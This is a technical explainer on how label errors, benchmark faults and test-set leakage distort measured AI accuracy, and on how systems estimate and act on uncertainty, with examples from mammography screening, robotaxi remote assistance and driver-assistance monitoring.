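Suppose a network sorts chest scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and is right 98% of the time, but 3% of the test labels are wrong at random. The network scores a point when it and the label are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because with only two classes, two wrong answers are the same answer. If $a$ is the true accuracy and $e$ is the share of wrong labels, the expected score is

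$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Suppose a network classifies 98% of scans correctly and 97% of the test labels are correct. With two classes and independent errors, the network's measured accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03, or 95.1%. A perfect network would score 97%. In a test of 10,000 scans, the first network would appear to make 488 errors, but 294 of these are label errors and only 194 are real network errors. Another 6 network errors go unnoticed because the label is wrong too.

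This is a false alarm, since the network appears to make more than twice as many errors as it actually does. A team that knows the label error rate can correct for it, here by calculating (95.12 − 3) / 94 = 98%. Random label errors don't change how networks rank, though they shrink the gap between these two from 2 points to 1.9.

Wrong labels can make a network look more accurate than it is if the network makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, all because labellers mistook a harmless kind of shadow for a tumour. A network trained on the same people's labels repeats the mistake on two thirds of those scans and gets everything else right. Its true accuracy is 98%, as before, but it scores 99%, two points more than a perfect network would.

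### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning, the method described above for training data, then showed each flagged item (or a sample of them, for the two largest sets) to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches.

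One method put the share of wrong labels in ImageNet at 5.8%, but experts then found that about 16% of the labels it had not flagged were also wrong, which put the total near 20%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two other relabellings, which put the error rate at 11.1% and 15.7% and agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. The measured error rate therefore depends on who does the relabelling.

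Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers on the whole test, but it almost reversed their order on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is expected, because a network that gives the original label for a mislabelled image cannot also give the corrected one. Still, the result means that the larger networks repeated the labellers' mistakes more often, as in the example of the shadow. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if mislabelled images made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

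### Audits of language-model benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test set that developers use to compare models. By early 2025, language models scored around 95% on many older benchmarks, and developers were retiring these on the assumption that the remaining errors came mostly from bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fifteen of these benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In one flawed question, someone "had 14 bags" of cookies, but the answer key gave the number of bags as 2.

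On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly, even though many of the questions were at primary-school level. The faulty questions had made the models look worse than they were and given developers an excuse to ignore real failures.

Checking an answer key against models' answers misses a bad question if every model agrees with the key. Stricter searches miss more. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Yue and Vance of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They looked for questions on which twelve models all chose the same answer and the key gave another. They found 69 among 5,406 questions, and the key was wrong in all 63 cases they could resolve. But the search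 caught only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that experts had already found.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the models' abilities as well as their answers. Normally, the better a model is, the more likely it is to match the key. If the key is wrong, better models match it less often. They describe the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key to a question as

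$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ is the steepness of the curve, and $c$ and $d$ are the rates at which very weak and arbitrarily strong models match the answer key. A program fits the curve twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flags the question if the second fits better. In a test using 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions, other language models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys to be wrong. This figure is less reliable than one from human experts. Some errors had been copied from older benchmarks into newer ones.

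When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking, but their agreement is a poor reason to overwrite it because models can make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models were both wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer in 64% to 74% of cases. The number of confirmed errors also depends on which models judge them and how many must agree. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one model confirmed 191 errors in a test set of human preferences, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

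The table compares several larger audits. The programming figures come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The mathematics figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic language model, gives the Arabic figures and cites the MMLU estimate.

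| Benchmark | Basis of the figure | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Estimate for the whole exam | 6.5% |
| Arabic benchmarks | 69,168 questions | 5.3% (0.6% to 18.2%, depending on the benchmark) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a strong model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 731 tasks | About 30% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 350 problems | 42% |

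The 59.4% figure covers only the audited tasks, so it is easy to misread as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, since nobody audited the other 362. Even 16% is a lot given that three engineers had already reviewed each task. In these tasks, a model repairs a program and hidden tests check the repair. Many of the tests were too strict. One required a function name that was not in the task description.

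OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July. Some of its tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to a review led by AI agents. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

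Benchmark builders often try to make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models get wrong, but this can also select items whose labels are wrong. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the method is meant to find. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label.

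Correcting the answers for those images changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved models in the top ten by up to two places. For MMLU, corrections changed the rankings in the worst-affected subjects. So far, label errors have distorted scores more than rankings. Distorted scores still matter to a hospital or a car maker, which needs to know how often a system fails as well as which system fails least.

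### Leakage

Leakage, or contamination, means that test items appear in the training data. Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It scores 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%, even if every label is right. Splitting data by patient or journey prevents one form of leakage, but public benchmarks can enter training data through any website that copies them.

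A developer can search its own training data for test items, although paraphrases and translations are easy to miss. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, so they look for signs that the model has memorized test items. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, the model mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, and correctly identified the setting's software release. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some tasks.

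Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models only the answer options of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. This test can err in both directions, because a model may guess a question from distinctive options or fail to reconstruct one it has seen. But the models' accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory probably explains only a small part of their scores. The format mattered much more. When the models had to answer without the options, as they would with real patients, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

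Agreement with wrong answer keys is another sign that a model has seen the test, since it would otherwise have little reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had trained on the test items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, its score overstates its ability. To help keep tests out of training data, their creators can keep them private, put them behind a password, or add a unique string of characters to each file so that model developers can filter it out.

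### What a clean test can prove

Now suppose that all the labels are right, nothing has leaked, and the network makes no errors in $n$ independent cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

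Testing 3,000 cases without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 cases raises the bound to 0.16%. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that wants fewer than one product in 10,000 to leave with an undetected defect. To support that with a test, the factory would have to inspect about 30,000 products and find no missed defects.

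The calculation assumes independent cases, but a camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 in 100 seconds, and they show much the same road. Suppose instead that the 3,000 pictures come from 100 journeys, 30 from each, and that errors within a journey have a correlation of 0.2. The pictures then count as roughly 440 independent ones under the survey formula used earlier for labels, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

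The bounds are much weaker for rare conditions. If 30 of the 3,000 pictures show snow at night, a perfect result on those 30 rules out only failure rates above about 10%. An owner who lives in the mountains should care more about that 10% bound than about the overall 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the sample. If 1% of road signs have a new design that is missing from the test, and the network always misreads it, the real failure rate is at least 1%, no matter how many old signs the network read correctly in the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends building language model benchmarks from data that represent the task.

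Wrong labels make very low failure rates especially hard to demonstrate. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect network would appear to fail about 90 times in 3,000 cases. People can recheck those 90, but they will miss cases where the network's output matches a wrong label, because these count as successes. They therefore have to recheck a sample of the successes too. Finding no errors in 300 successes shows only that fewer than about 1% of all successes are wrong. If the team repairs the network after each failure and repeats the same test until it passes, the result proves little, and the team needs to test the network on new cases.

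### Testing the uncertainty estimate

A network that knows when it is likely to be wrong can be useful even if it fails fairly often, but that ability needs its own test. As Sicking and colleagues point out, datasets rarely contain the right uncertainty for a single input, so most tests compare confidence with errors over many predictions. Suppose a sign recogniser makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence:

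| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 7 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6 points. Comparing overall confidence (83.5%) with overall accuracy (79.5%) would give only 4 points, because the recogniser's underconfidence at 60% cancels part of its overconfidence elsewhere. For a car, the last row is probably the most important. Its 500 predictions at 95% confidence should include 25 errors, but they include 60.

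Label errors also distort this test. If the tumour network from the start of this section assigns 98% confidence to its prediction for every scan, it is perfectly calibrated, but it appears overconfident by 2.9 points when measured against the faulty labels. Recalibrating it on those labels will make it underconfident.

Even a calibration error of zero can hide a failure in a subgroup. Suppose the recogniser makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence and 900 are correct. By day it gets 837 of 900 right (93%), but at night only 63 of 100. It is overconfident by 27 percentage points at night, and its slight underconfidence by day cancels this out in the overall result. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) therefore proposes repeating the calibration test for subgroups of inputs that share a feature. This takes a lot of data, because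 with only 100 night-time predictions, the true accuracy at night could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 72%. It also misses failures in subgroups that nobody has thought to check.

### Calibration after the data change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues made the standard comparison of uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. They trained networks on images, text and ad-click records, then tested them on increasingly altered data, such as blurred or rotated pictures. With every method, calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on unaltered data but fell behind under strong shift, and deep ensembles performed best overall.

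The more recent results from Hekler, Roschewitz and their colleagues, described earlier, are more mixed, and in some of them a shift in the data even improved calibration. A good calibration score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, so engineers should test calibration on both and keep monitoring it after release.

A change in difficulty can have the same effect as a change in the pictures. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines a common way to measure a language model's confidence, which is to collect several answers and see whether they agree. On three medical benchmarks, all eight answers agreed for 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, all eight agreed for only 29%, so the measure did respond to difficulty, but 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A clinic that chose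 to trust every unanimous answer based on results from the easier questions would be relying on mostly wrong answers to the harder ones.

### Spotting errors and deciding when to abstain

Researchers often judge an uncertainty estimate by its AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. A system that abstains when uncertainty is high has a slightly different goal, to make few errors among the answers it does give. Suppose a network answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Estimator A ranks nine of the errors as the most uncertain answers and the tenth as the most certain. Estimator B ranks all ten errors in the middle, with 50 correct answers more certain and 40 less certain. A has the higher AUROC, 0.90 against 0.56, but if the system gives only its 50 most certain answers, it makes one error with A and none with B.

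| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Errors if the system gives its 90 most certain answers | 1 | 10 |
| Errors if it gives its 50 most certain answers | 1 | 0 |

Estimator A is far better at spotting errors overall, and it suits a system that has to answer nearly every case better than B does. Estimator B is safer for a system that can pass half its cases to a person. A single AUROC cannot show this difference because it averages over the whole ranking, while the system uses only one threshold.

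AUROC also does not measure how often the network is wrong. A network that errs on 20% of cases needs a very good uncertainty estimator to make as few mistakes as one that errs on 2% and abstains at random. Both effects may help explain why Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that different methods did best at detecting errors and at deciding when to withhold an answer. The factory in Sicking and colleagues' example should therefore decide what share of products its inspectors can examine by hand, then count the defects among those the network passes without inspection.

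## How can a running system act on its uncertainty?

The right response to uncertainty depends on its cause, the time available and who or what can take over. A factory can send doubtful products to an inspector because the products can wait. A car travelling at 30 metres per second has much less time. When a laboratory result is uncertain, a new blood sample may be more useful than a second opinion.

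### Matching the response to the cause

| Likely cause | What the system can do now | What engineers can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Poor input quality, such as mud or glare | Take another reading, use another sensor, slow down | Improve the sensor or keep it clean |
| An outcome that varies, such as a cyclist who may turn | Slow down and leave more room | Record something that helps to predict it |
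| Too few similar training examples | Ask a person or switch to a simpler function | Collect and label more examples, then retrain |
| Use outside the operating domain | Hand over control or stop in a safe place | Block such use, or train and test for it |

A system can fall back on a simpler function, one that needs less information. For example, a car that cannot read the speed limit signs can switch to cruise control at a speed the driver chooses.

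The cause of uncertainty is not always obvious from its size. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, small networks sorted blood cells from 100 healthy donors by type, and a separate program estimated the uncertainty for each cell. The paper examines three doubtful samples. In the first, two types of cell overlapped in the measurements, so the laboratory needed new blood or different chemical markers, and sorting the same data by hand would not have helped much. In the second, the network had misclassified a cluster of cells, which an expert could correct by hand. In the third, the network was right and the experts' labels were less accurate. A rule that sent all three samples to an expert for re-sorting would have helped with only one. Telling the three cases apart required a plot of the individual cells, with the uncertain ones in darker colours.

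When there is no time to investigate, a system can replace an uncertain estimate with a cautious one. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls this value overriding and gives the example of friction between tyres and road. Suppose a network estimates the friction coefficient at 0.7, which gives a braking distance of 29 metres from 20 metres per second. If the uncertainty is above a fixed limit, the car can assume a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3 and allow 68 metres. It can also subtract a safety margin from the estimate. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the car can assume a coefficient of 0.5 and allow 41 metres, with about a 2% chance that the road is more slippery than assumed.

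The limit on acceptable uncertainty can also vary with the risk. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) concludes that accepting more uncertainty in low-risk situations improves performance, since a car on an empty road need not brake whenever its perception is uncertain. But the car must also perceive that the road is empty, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* points out that this makes the argument circular unless engineers can show that this perception is reliable too.

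### When to answer and when to refer

Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. The threshold follows from two costs. Let $C_E$ be the cost of an error, $C_R$ the cost of referring a case to a person, and $p$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering costs $(1-p)\,C_E$ on average, so the model should answer when this is no more than $C_R$:

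$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

If an error carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the system answers when its confidence is at least 95% and refers the case otherwise. This rule depends on calibration, because if answers given with 95% confidence are correct only 85% of the time, answering carries an average loss of 15, three times that of referral.

This version assumes that the person is always right. If people get a share $h$ of the referred cases wrong, the expected cost of a referral is $C_R + h\,C_E$, and the threshold falls to $1 - h - C_R/C_E$. If $h$ is 3%, the threshold is 92%. The formula also assumes that all errors cost the same. When they don't, as with the signs for 30 and 80, the system has to compare the expected loss of each possible action, including referral.

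Suppose a network inspects 1,000 products and classifies 920 correctly. The factory refers the 200 least confident predictions to its inspectors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the network | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Referred | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Coverage, here the share of cases the model answers, is 80%. The error rate on answered cases is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%, compared with 8% without referral. At the costs above, referral cuts the total cost from 8,000 to 3,000 if the inspectors make no mistakes.

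Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe the benefit of blocking outputs as turning wrong outputs into missing ones. The rest of a machine can easily detect a missing output and respond to it, but a wrong output looks the same as a correct one. Their program, SPROUT, combines several uncertainty measures to decide which outputs to block. Zoppi et al. count remaining errors as a share of all cases, which here gives 2% instead of 2.5%, so anyone comparing two systems should check which figure is reported for each.

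A perfect uncertainty estimate would have put all 80 errors among the 200 referrals. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't achieve this. If recalibration lowers every confidence but keeps the order, the factory's 200 least confident predictions stay the same, and the same 20 errors get through. Calibration helps set the threshold correctly, but the ranking determines how many errors fall below it. One of Rabanser's methods improves the ranking without training several networks, as a deep ensemble requires. It saves copies of a network during a single training run and treats a prediction as doubtful if their predictions differ.

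### Conformal prediction

A system can also answer with a list of possibilities. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the true answer at a fixed rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a simple version for classifiers. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

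1. Set aside 99 labelled pictures and keep them out of training.
2. Give each picture a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new picture, list every class whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 20%.

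If a picture's probabilities are 84% for "limit 30", 11% for "limit 80" and 5% for "stop", its list contains only "limit 30". If they are 55%, 35% and 10%, the list contains both speed limits, and the car can drive at the lower one.

The method works because the new picture is one more draw from the same source, so the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The chance that this score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score is therefore at least 90%, and at most 91% if there are no ties. This holds even if the network is poor, although its lists will then be long.

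For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error divided by the network's predicted standard deviation. If the 90th smallest score is 2.1, an estimate of 20 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres becomes a range from 15.8 to 24.2 metres.

The guarantee is easy to overstate, partly because "coverage" now means the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. With only 99 calibration cases, one system's coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a guarantee that applies to a single system in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*.

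The 90% coverage is also an average over easy and hard cases. If nine tenths of the pictures are easy and have 95% coverage, coverage for the hard ones can be as low as 45%. Engineers can calibrate separately for night-time or for each type of sign, but then they need enough labelled cases in every group.

The guarantee also does not apply to just the cases a system chooses to answer. Suppose a car acts on a reading only when the list has a single sign, which happens for 60 pictures out of 100. If all ten lists that miss the true sign are among those 60, the car is wrong in about 17% of the cases where it acts.

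Distribution shift invalidates the guarantee, because the new picture's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If snow lowers the true sign's probability below 20% in three pictures out of ten, coverage drops to 70%. Manchingal notes that conformal methods need an explicit extension to handle such shift. Angelopoulos and Bates describe extensions for some kinds of shift, but none can add a newly introduced sign to the list if the network has no output for it.

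### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE developed the uncertainty wrapper to measure the three layers that Kläs and Vollmer distinguished. The wrapper is a separate model that treats the network as a black box and estimates how likely the network's output is to be wrong. Its inputs are quality factors such as rain, darkness or the size of a sign in the picture, some of which can come from other sensors.

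A decision tree uses these factors to divide the operating domain into groups with similar error rates. It might separate wet from dry conditions, then small signs from large ones. Engineers then run the network on fresh, representative data and count the errors in each group. To avoid understating the risk, the wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If the network misreads 4 of 2,000 large signs in dry weather, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.7%. In a group with only 200 pictures, the bound is at least 3.4%, even if the network reads them all correctly.

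The wrapper's second part, the scope check, adds the chance that the car is outside its operating domain, so a 1% chance raises the 0.7% to 1.7%. An engineer can read the tree and check whether its groups make sense, which is much harder with a network's weights. However, the boundaries between groups are sharp, so slightly heavier rain can change the estimate abruptly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* addresses this problem.

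In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a version that uses several pictures of the same sign. They took 1,307 series of pictures from cars approaching German signs and added nine kinds of defect, such as haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on weather records. The network misread 7.89% of single pictures. A majority vote over the pictures seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth picture.

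Estimating the uncertainty of such a vote is harder than taking the vote, because the errors are not independent. Mud that hides a digit in one picture also hides it in the next. If the errors were independent, the chance of misreading all ten pictures would be about one in 100 billion. Multiplying the uncertainties assumes this independence and gave highly overconfident results. Using the highest uncertainty in the series was far too cautious. The wrapper instead learned from features of the series, such as the share of readings that agreed with the majority. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound on the uncertainty of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. A wrapper that assessed each picture separately had a lowest bound more than twice as high, and could give it to only about half as many cases.

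A car that acted only on those cases would have a selective coverage of about 66%. However, the weather in this test was artificial, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope check because all the pictures were within the operating domain. The stated confidence may also be too high, because the calibration pictures came from 392 series, each used 28 times with different defects, and so are not independent.

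The blood-cell study had this problem too. Its wrappers gave a 99% confidence range for each cell type's share of a sample. The range usually contained the true share and tended to be wider when the network was wrong, but it was too narrow for the sample with the misclassified cluster. The study suggests this may be because cells from one donor are not independent. Its calibration set had 2.3 million cells but only 33 samples.

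### Watching for drift

A drift monitor can detect changes that a GPS-based scope check misses because nobody listed them. It compares recent inputs with the training data as a whole. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* describes SafeML, which makes this comparison using statistical distances. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training pictures are darker than a certain level but 75% of the latest ones are, the distance is at least 0.45. When the distance is above a threshold, the system can reject the network's outputs or switch to another mode.

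SafeML does not provide the threshold, and *Keep your Distance* (2022) looks for systematic ways to choose both the threshold and the number of pictures. Using fewer pictures is faster but, at a given threshold, causes more false alarms. With 50 independent pictures and no drift, the distance exceeds 0.19 by chance about one time in 20. With 1,000 pictures, the corresponding distance is 0.04, so the monitor can detect much smaller changes, but it has to collect all the pictures first.

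An operator also can't tell from a distance of 0.45 how many more errors to expect. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* converts the distance into an expected loss of accuracy. Engineers add increasing amounts of blur, fog or both to labelled pictures and divide them into 1,500 batches of 50. They measure each batch's distance from the training data and the network's error rate on it, then fit a curve to the results. In use, the monitor calculates the distance for a new batch and reads the expected error rate from the curve.

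The estimates were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of ordinary traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 for photographs of house numbers, which the sign recogniser was never meant to read. The contrast was smaller for a person detector, with estimates of 0.01 to 0.15 on familiar pictures and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from another dataset. Telling datasets apart is easier than predicting accuracy, and a curve based on blur and fog may be wrong for snow or a new camera. A monitor that averages over 50 pictures can also miss one strange sign among 49 ordinary ones.

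### Trials in breast screening

Breast screening provides the largest tests of deferral, because many countries already have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. The AI system labelled 57% of the examinations "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed an alert if the radiologist had judged the examination harmless. It showed neither a label nor an alert for the rest.

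With the system, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the system, and some used it mainly for examinations already labelled "normal". Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the result held up in several checks. It is less clear how much the women benefited, because a large part of the increase came from very early cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

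In the group examined with AI, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations labelled "normal", about one in 7,700. They could find them only because they still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, but "normal" examinations took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67. At those speeds, total reading time would have fallen by about 43%.

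A Dutch study tested referral based on an explicit uncertainty estimate. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the researchers used 41,469 past examinations, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI system decided alone when the entropy of its prediction was low, and two radiologists read the rest. It decided 38% of cases, and recall and detection rates were almost the same as when two radiologists read every case. Its AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on the low-entropy cases and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty estimate separated easier cases from harder ones. But the radiologists' readings came from ordinary screening, so the study cannot show how radiologists would perform if they read only the referred cases.

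A threshold that works on old data may fail in a clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system on 9,266 women at 12 London sites in 2023, which did not affect their care. The researchers had set the system's threshold with data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the system recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

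The system's AUROC was 0.98 before and after the move to the clinics. It still ranked the women well, but the old threshold was in the wrong place on that ranking. The researchers noticed the problem quickly because recall rates are available within days. A fall in the detection rate would have been much harder to notice, since there were only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women and the numbers varied a lot from week to week.

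### Robotaxis and remote helpers

Waymo's driverless taxis refer some decisions to people by radio. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes a team of "fleet response" agents who respond to the cars' requests. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests caused delays and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service.

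Long delays build up when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. The average workload is a poor measure of this risk, because one event can make every car in a city uncertain at once. Waiting cars can also block each other. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, agents may have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

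In the cost rule, a long queue raises the cost of referral. If that cost rises from 5 to 20, the threshold for answering falls from 95% to 80%, so the system refers fewer cases. Waymo's remedy also reduces referrals, by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This is safer than lowering the threshold if the information makes the cars' decisions more reliable.

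Quick answers can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No". According to the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its software in December, after at least 19 illegal passes. The referral worked as intended, but the agent made a mistake. Waiting behind a bus does little harm and hitting a child would be terrible, so a designer could require a second agent to confirm before the car moves.

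A driver assistance system has to detect its own limits early enough for the driver to respond. Tesla's system, FSD, relies on cameras and has a monitor that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust makes the cameras unreliable. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the monitor may have failed to do so. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) wrote to Tesla in July to ask, among other things, whether drivers get enough time to respond.

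At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 150 metres before braking. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a warning given when an obstacle appears is too late, so the monitor has to detect the fog itself.

### The limits of human backup

People who work with a reliable system may stop checking it, which is called automation bias. In the German trial, alerts appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement, which limits this effect, but the "normal" labels were visible before the reading. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a label. Most of the labelled examinations were probably easier, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from trust in the label. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the labels may have reduced unnecessary recalls through automation bias, but the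 same bias could make a radiologist overlook a cancer.

The cost rule gives a rough estimate of how much tiredness matters. If an inspector's error rate rises from 3% in the morning to 8% late in a shift, the average cost of a referral rises from 8 to 13, and the best threshold for the network falls from 92% to 87%. Some cases worth referring in the morning are therefore not worth referring late in the shift, so the factory should measure its inspectors' errors as well as the network's.

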